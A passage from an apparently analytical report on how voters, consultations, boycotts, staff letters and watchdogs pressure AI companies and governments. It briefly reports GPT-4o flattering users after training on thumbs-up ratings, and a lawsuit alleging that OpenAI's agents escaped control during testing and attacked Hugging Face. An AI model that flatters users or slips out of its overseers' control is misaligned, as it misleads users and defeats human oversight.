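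The bans also deprive places of the investment and tax revenue that data centres bring. Mamo, a critic of the industry's politics, points out that some parts of the country want them. The industry's trade group said that Monterey Park's vote signalled to developers that the area was "closed for business".

A single local ban probably does very little to AI risk directly, and even that small effect may not be good. The political effect could be larger. Politicians have now seen voters of both parties reject something the AI industry badly wants, so they have less reason to fear voting against the industry on other issues. But they may conclude only that they should protect people from higher electricity bills. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had already tried that with a bill to stop data centres from passing grid costs on to households. The bill failed, and he lost to Brown.

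### What the next Congress can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The politicians who won are friendlier to regulation.

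Any such law would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. He has tied himself closely to the industry. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". He might sign a narrow bill with Republican support, or a budget he needs that contains a safety measure. But a law that lets regulators block a model looks difficult to enact before 2029 unless another accident changes his mind.

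The new majority can do some things without him, such as subpoena OpenAI's logs and block federal preemption of state AI laws. It will also hear from campaigners who claim to speak for the voters. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. That threat is hard to assess because so few people said AI drove their vote.

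States may act first. Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after campaigning for tough limits on data centres, which many companies want to build in those states, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A governor who wants to keep that promise can start with power bills and water permits, without having to decide whether the AI models in the data centres are safe.

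## Public consultations and citizens' assemblies

Voters, marchers and letter-writers have to compete for politicians' attention, but in a consultation a government or company has already agreed to listen, or at least wants to appear to have done so. It may invite anyone to comment on a draft, bring hundreds of organisations together to work on a text, or ask a few dozen citizens chosen by lot for recommendations.

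*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of public participation on eight rungs, by how much power they give people over the outcome. It was written when American officials were promising poor neighbourhoods a say in urban renewal. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials aim to educate or cure the participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can speak but officials still decide. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people can bargain with officials or outvote them.

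Arnstein called consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual". At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they wanted a health clinic, which one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. But she also described a case in Denver where consultation changed a plan. Planners wanted to teach poor residents to be better consumers because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, which the planners hadn't known, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

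The ladder implies that more public power is always better, which is doubtful when the question is whether a model could help someone make a virus. For any exercise, it still matters who chose the question, who took part and who had to act on the answer.

### Comments from three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three governments that had invited public comment on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. The United States asked about open-weight models, where anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model.

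Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is roughly one for every 52,000 people in Australia, one million in the United States and 700,000 in Colombia. The table breaks down the published submissions.

| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and research groups | 66 | 25 | 42 |
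| Non-profits | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 30 | 9 | – |
| Government bodies | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Total published | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The Colombian column isn't strictly comparable, because respondents there stated on the form which sector they worked in. Even so, more than half of those who answered were academics.

The low totals matter less than they seem to, because a thousand people chosen at random would tell an official more about public opinion than a million volunteers. But the three governments did little to reach anyone beyond the usual commenters. American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, then asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people nine days to comment, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Australia did best, with two months for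 comments, a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. Its public may also have been more motivated, since an inquiry was then reporting on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients.

Aaronson and Moreno then looked for signs that the comments had changed anything. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, although the ministry said it had incorporated contributions. The American report acknowledged the comments without showing what they had influenced. Australia published a response that linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group that ran until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia.

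Officials may also have listened to comments even when no record shows it. Many of the anonymous American commenters defended open models, and the government's report in July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being. The comments may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may already have held that view. Commenters can't tell which, so they have little reason to put time into the next consultation. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation.

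*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the state's SB 53, handled this better, though with fewer people. It summarises more than 60 submissions on an earlier draft and explains how the expert group used them. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

### Whose comments change a rule

Since 1946, American federal agencies have had to publish most proposed rules for comment before making them final. Researchers can therefore check whether the final text moved towards what particular commenters wanted. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters had no important effect. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

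The White House budget office reviews many rules before they are published, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied over 1,500 rules at this stage. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

If someone challenges a rule in court, the agency has to show that it dealt with the serious points in the comments, so it has to answer a detailed technical objection but not a letter asking for safe AI. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, cites a study of 90 American rules on toxic substances in which regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments. Some of their influence may be deserved, because a chemical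 company knows what a new filter would cost. But an agency that hears only from the company may not know if the company's estimate is too high.

Sending more letters is an unreliable way to influence a rule. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions do better when more members of Congress support them, but that legislators side disproportionately with business. Campaigners may have more influence if they choose unlikely partners. Maraam Dwidar's research, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond more to coalitions of organisations that represent different kinds of people. For example, a union, a church and a group of security researchers could submit a joint comment on AI testing that includes the wording they want in the rule. None of these studies covers frontier AI, though, where developers may have an even larger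 advantage in expertise than chemical companies do.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was a much larger exercise, and participants could negotiate over drafts. The AI Act sets broad duties for companies that develop such models, and a company can sign the code to show how it meets them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to prove compliance another way.

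The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts, invited comments on each and finished in July 2025. In a closing message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 pieces of feedback.

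Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half the invitation list. The roughly 350 organisations outside these workshops were limited to crowded online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for one another's, and officials normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

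*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had had the same opportunity through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which says developers had extra workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a reasonable argument for consulting developers separately, since they know what their systems can do and would have to carry out the measures, but it doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until the end.

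The process was least open at the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, members of the European Parliament later complained that Parliament had not been consulted, while most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft. Participants who had commented on three drafts had little chance to respond to later changes, which they had not seen.

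The drafts themselves show what changed, mostly as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) describes it:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: developers must assess the risk | Third draft: moved to a list of risks for possible consideration |
| Theft of model weights | Third draft: security strong enough to stop well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers | Final: developers choose and justify their own security goal |
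| Published safety summaries | Third draft: expected for each model | Final: developers may skip models at least as safe as an earlier one |
| Copyright | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" on several points | Final: firmer commitments |
| Records of serious incidents | Third draft: keep for three years | Final: keep for five years |

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words. That is good evidence that the companies coordinated, though the experts could have had their own reasons for making the change. Dawn reported that EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code. The copyright and record-keeping changes presumably went against companies' preferences, and an industry association still called the final code too prescriptive.

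Groups outside the industry sometimes got what they wanted too. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, objected to measures requiring filters on what models produce, because filters can block lawful speech. The experts deleted those measures in the second draft. AI companies didn't want them either, which probably helped.

The campaigners' complaint about discrimination is serious, but the code kept most of its provisions on catastrophic risk. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by Gilbert + Tobin, lists the four risks the final version singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's behaviour. The weaker rule on theft matters more for catastrophic risk, because a criminal who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

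Companies had the most bargaining power because the Commission needed their signatures. Meta said in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. If the other large developers had followed, the code would have been close to useless, so each of them could ask for concessions in return for staying. When Reporters Without Borders withdrew, the drafting continued without it.

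### How a citizens' assembly works

Open consultations attract people with a strong interest or a job in the subject. A mini-public is meant to avoid this by selecting participants by lottery. Organisers invite a small group of citizens who resemble the population, give them time to study an issue, and ask what they would recommend.

In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers draw the final group from those who accept an invitation, using quotas for characteristics such as age, education and region. Members read a briefing, question experts who disagree with one another, and discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator. Then they draft recommendations and vote on them. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected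 addresses, balanced by age and sex, and 40 people took part. They produced 20 recommendations, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

The lottery only partly prevents self-selection, because people can decline. Suppose 7,000 people are invited and half of them are interested in AI. If 10% of the interested half and 2% of the others accept, the pool will have 350 interested volunteers and 70 uninterested ones, so 83% of it will be interested. Quotas for age and sex won't correct this. Paying members and covering childcare help, because they give people who aren't interested in AI a reason to come.

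A small group can also miss people entirely. If 5% of the population belongs to some group that AI affects badly, the chance that none of them is among 40 randomly chosen members is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. Among 24 members it is 29%. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they have thought of it beforehand.

A deliberative poll uses a larger group, whose members don't have to agree on anything. Participants answer a survey, discuss the issue and answer the survey again, while a control group answers without the discussion. In October 2025, Stanford researchers held one on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that help make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Percentages for the Colorado group have a margin of error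 of about 14 points because it was so small.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, dismisses such polls as interactive surveys because participants can't write proposals. That is a real loss, but the polls have a control group, which assemblies usually lack. Without one, it is hard to tell whether members changed their minds because of the discussion or because of something in the news.

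### What discussion does to opinions

The effect of a discussion on people's views depends heavily on how organisers run it. In 2019, Stanford researchers brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. But in 2005, Cass Sunstein and two colleagues gathered small groups of liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. After the groups talked among themselves, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

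The Texas organisers mixed people with different views, gave them balanced briefings and provided moderators. The Colorado groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefings or moderators. Whoever chooses the groups and writes the briefing can therefore influence the result, even without telling anyone what to think. An assembly on superintelligence might reach quite different conclusions depending on whether it heard first from Geoffrey Hinton or from a company's head of product.

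Members may also end up with views that the public doesn't share, because most people haven't spent four weekends on the subject, and politicians are accountable to those people too. Ireland dealt with this by letting voters decide on the most famous recommendation of its 2016–2018 citizens' assembly, to lift the constitutional ban on abortion. The government and parliament put it to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it. France promised to pass on the proposals of its 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

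Assemblies on AI have so far placed less obligation on anyone to respond. In 2024, an Irish organisation of patient groups, charities, scientists and companies convened a jury of 24 people on AI in health care. The jury made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), but ministers had no obligation to read them. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI and other technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report from Edinburgh calls for a permanent assembly in Britain, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

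### What became of the developers' experiments

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic was training its models partly on a list of principles it called a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most popular statements into a second constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

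Anthropic never replaced its own constitution with the public's. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle, about respecting disability rights, from the experiment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long document written mainly by its staff.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It reported on their work the following January and set up a small team to continue it. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its written rules for its models. It changed some of the rules in response, but the company decided which changes to accept, and it put off or rejected others.

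More companies are now involved. A Stanford forum on AI agents in autumn 2025 began with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Microsoft and DoorDash joined later, and the lab planned another forum for 2026 with more partners.

These exercises mostly concern how a product should behave once it exists. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers asked for playgrounds, and she suspected they would have ranked free health insurance higher if anyone had told them it was possible. Similarly, someone who helps choose an AI agent's privacy settings might have preferred to discuss whether the company should build a more powerful agent at all. The Collective Intelligence Project, which has worked on public input for years, acknowledges in *Democracy and AI* that "usable leverage remains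 limited".

### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation consults people mainly to make its decisions look legitimate. Organisers choose a safe question, ignore awkward answers and then announce that the public was involved. Participants waste their time, and critics who took part find it harder to object afterwards. When the EU's code came out, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", although some participants had spent the meetings on mute.

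One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying in the process let officials "rubber stamp it", but that leaving might lower even the bare minimum. Both fears were reasonable. A small charity lacks the leverage of a large developer, which could make the code worthless by leaving. If the charity left, officials would mostly just face fewer objections.

Even a weak consultation can give people something to use, but only if organisers publish the drafts and the comments. Participants in the EU process could compare each draft with the last and show journalists and members of parliament what had been removed. Without the drafts, nobody outside the Commission and the companies would have known that an earlier version included a minimum standard for protecting model weights. Participants in a company forum don't have this advantage if they never see the decision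 their answers were meant to inform.

A group invited to take part can protect itself by asking what decision is still open, who will make it, and whether that person will publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation. If nobody can name an open decision, the group's staff would probably do more good on other work.

### Which questions to ask the public

Only specialists with access to a model can find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards would survive a determined attack. Public discussion can't answer those questions. But the specialists' results don't settle how much danger is acceptable or who should bear it, and their expertise gives them no special authority on either. Suppose testers estimate that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and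 the model might save far more lives in hospitals. Some people would accept that risk, and others would refuse because those at risk never agreed to it and the company keeps the profit.

The two kinds of question are harder to separate when specialists' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred, as they do for loss of control. An assembly can't work out who is right, but it can decide how cautious to be while nobody knows, and whether developers should have to prove that a system is safe or regulators should have to prove that it is dangerous. It would have to settle such rules in advance, since an assembly takes months and a company may release several models in that time.

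People without expertise can also spot gaps in a law. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people two unfamiliar AI bills. When asked what they would change, most wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. Someone who has spent a year drafting a bill may no longer think to ask these useful questions.

Under the EU's code, each developer that signs the safety chapter sets its own criteria for which severe risks are acceptable, then decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office can examine the result, and it must review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission. A citizens' assembly could propose a common limit on acceptable risk before the next review, and specialists could then test whether each model stays within it.

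## Pressure on AI companies from customers, staff and civil society

An AI developer can add a safety test or delay a release without waiting for a legislature, so campaigners also press companies directly. Executives may give in because customers are leaving or because they fear losing researchers, who are expensive to replace. Investors dislike scandals, especially before a company sells shares to the public. Bad publicity can damage a company's reputation even among people who have never used its products, and a small concession may prevent a stricter law later.

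### How boycotts work

Boycott organisers usually hope to cost the company money, but they rarely cost it much. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, the management professor Brayden King gives two reasons. Many people who agree with a boycott keep buying out of habit, and the keenest boycotters may never have been customers. For example, animal-rights activists who boycott KFC probably didn't eat much fried chicken before.

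*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Some organisers plan for this. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes the Earth Island Institute's boycott of Heinz, which sold tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins. The institute's director didn't expect to dent sales, but thought that a company with a wholesome image would hate to be known for slaughtering dolphins. Heinz conceded in 1990.

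Investors react to the coverage too. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement of a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a 0.7% fall would have come to $3.5 billion. If 1.5 million subscribers cancelled a $20 monthly plan for a year, OpenAI would lose

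1.5 million × $20 × 12 = $360 million,

or about a tenth as much. The comparison is loose, because a share price can recover within a week and OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded.

About a quarter of the boycotts King studied won some concession, but he could only include boycotts that a national newspaper had covered. If one boycott in ten gets such coverage and the others achieve nothing, the overall success rate would be about 2.5%. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found that established organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters all bring boycotts more coverage.

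A company can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies publicized their good works more, especially when the boycott got a lot of attention. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements about its support for traditional values. An AI company facing a boycott might announce a grant for safety research, which could be useful but wouldn't change how it tests its own models.

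Boycotts can also lead politicians to distance themselves from the targeted companies. McDonnell and Werner (2016) found that politicians returned a larger share of boycotted companies' campaign donations, and that these companies received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, was mostly about politics. Its organisers objected, among other things, to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the argument that switching to a rival takes ten seconds and costs nothing.

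At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. The table shows what happened in the American app market on Saturday 28 February. The figures come from Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* and Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

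| Measure | Change from the day before |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% |
| ChatGPT downloads | Down 13% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% |
| Claude downloads | Up 51% or 88%, depending on the source |

A 295% rise means almost four times as many people as usual removed the app that day, which could still be a small share of its users. If 0.1% of users normally uninstall an app on a given day, the same rise would bring that to about 0.4%.

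QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million actions, counting shares of a message about the boycott. OpenAI had said that week that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, including about 50 million paying subscribers. If every action had been a different person leaving, ChatGPT would have lost 0.17% of its users, or 3% of its subscribers if everyone who left had been paying. The campaign did better at getting attention. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, though the analytics firm Similarweb warned that other factors may have helped, according to Tech Newsday.

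Within days, Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added wording to the contract that bars intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change was real but narrow, and OpenAI kept the deal. Employees and legal experts were also criticising it, so the boycotters can claim only part of the credit.

The boycott also did not clearly reduce the risk from frontier AI. Many of the people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, whose developer is also racing to build more capable models. But they rewarded a company for refusing a contract on principle, which might encourage other companies to do the same.

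### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Customers can also press a company to undo a change that made its product safer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything they told it, including bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings, which users had given to flattering answers.

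OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 gave flattering replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Many users hated the switch. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed it as they would miss a friend. They complained on Reddit and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and the next day Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back. A week later, OpenAI announced it was making GPT-5 warmer.

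These users got what they wanted within about a day, faster than any safety campaign has. They were paying customers with one simple demand, which OpenAI could meet by restoring an old model. Users also notice immediately when a chatbot becomes less warm, whereas they can't see whether its developer skipped a test for bioweapons risk.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Families had also sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. It was understandable that some users wanted the model back, since most of them had come to no harm. But doing what they asked would have meant keeping the more flattering model.

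### Two attorneys general and OpenAI's nonprofit

The campaign over OpenAI's ownership won more than any boycott, largely because two officials could block the company's plan. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that a new for-profit company run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

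Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened the review in October 2024. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charitable assets in that state.

In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former OpenAI employees and others also urged the two attorneys general to stop the plan, in a campaign called Not For Private Gain. On 5 May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI still told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that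 the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

The final deal, in October 2025, came with 20 conditions. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Subject | Before | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
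| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full | None | Safety and security decisions, and appointing the company's directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The most useful condition for safety is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), which lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it weakens the nonprofit's rights.

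Jennings had opened her review six months before the petition, so campaigners didn't start this process. But they probably made it easier for the attorneys general to insist on tough terms, by supplying legal arguments and showing that people would object to a weak deal. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over its structure. The attorneys general had the most power over the outcome, since OpenAI badly wanted their approval.

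How well the nonprofit's new powers work depends on its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. That gave it two such directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The review also says that the agreement requires proper staffing for the safety committee, but the agreement has no such condition.

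The nonprofit's right to more shares, however, takes effect if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, that would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

### Letters from staff

Employees have more leverage than most customers, but they don't always use it for safety. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

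A staff letter helped to reverse the decision by OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without staff. Many of the signatories were about to sell shares in a deal that Altman's departure had put at risk.

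In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

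OpenAI and Anthropic could easily endorse the signers' call for government action because the signers asked nothing of their employers. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so the call was not much of a challenge to management. But hundreds of people in the industry have now said publicly that it may need to slow down, which makes it harder for executives to dismiss the idea as ignorant.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired two months later included Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety committee and two other oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety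 team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Employees' fear of speaking could make another letter harder to organise than the July one, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

### Who checks the promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Google, promised to publish how they would manage severe risks and to report on their models' capabilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no safety report on it until mid-April, and that first report had few details. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

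When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a separate report on severe risks. This was close to what the parliamentarians wanted, but it is weak evidence of their influence, because Google had since signed the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 was about to require similar reports.

Several groups score companies on promises like these. Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared what 16 companies had disclosed with eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The companies averaged 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more subjects, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's grade rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind's from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+.

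These small gains don't show that the models became safer. Graders must rely mostly on public documents and companies' answers to questionnaires, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had. It may also lose marks for keeping good security measures secret. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so a company may dismiss a bad grade as political.

Checking a specific promise with a date seems to work better, since a missed deadline is hard to dispute. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a new version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the new framework in August, though it might have done so anyway.

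Laws such as SB 53 require developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so watchdogs that could once only embarrass a company can now give evidence of a violation to an official who can seek a fine. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

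Safety frameworks and reports may still miss much of what matters. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that he had left because the company was in such a constant rush to release models that it could no longer take enough care, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

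A company's public assurances can also be used as evidence against it in court. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and company in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while breaking its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

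Bonta is suing under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not the agreement he signed in 2025. The safety committee's power to halt a release would have done little in July anyway, because the agents escaped during testing. If he wins, developers may take more care to keep their promises, or they may make vaguer ones. Lawsuits give companies a reason not to publish the detailed commitments that scorecards encourage.

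### Rivals, business customers and second thoughts

A developer that yields to pressure may fall behind one that doesn't. On 24 February 2026, four days before Claude reached the top of the App Store, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors continued. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections. Whether each company keeps its promise therefore depends partly on its least careful competitor, which may be in China or have little reputation for safety to lose.

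Ordinary customers also have less power over a company that sells mainly to businesses. In 2025, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers. If 5% of a similar company's individual customers left and took 5% of their spending with them, it would lose only

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

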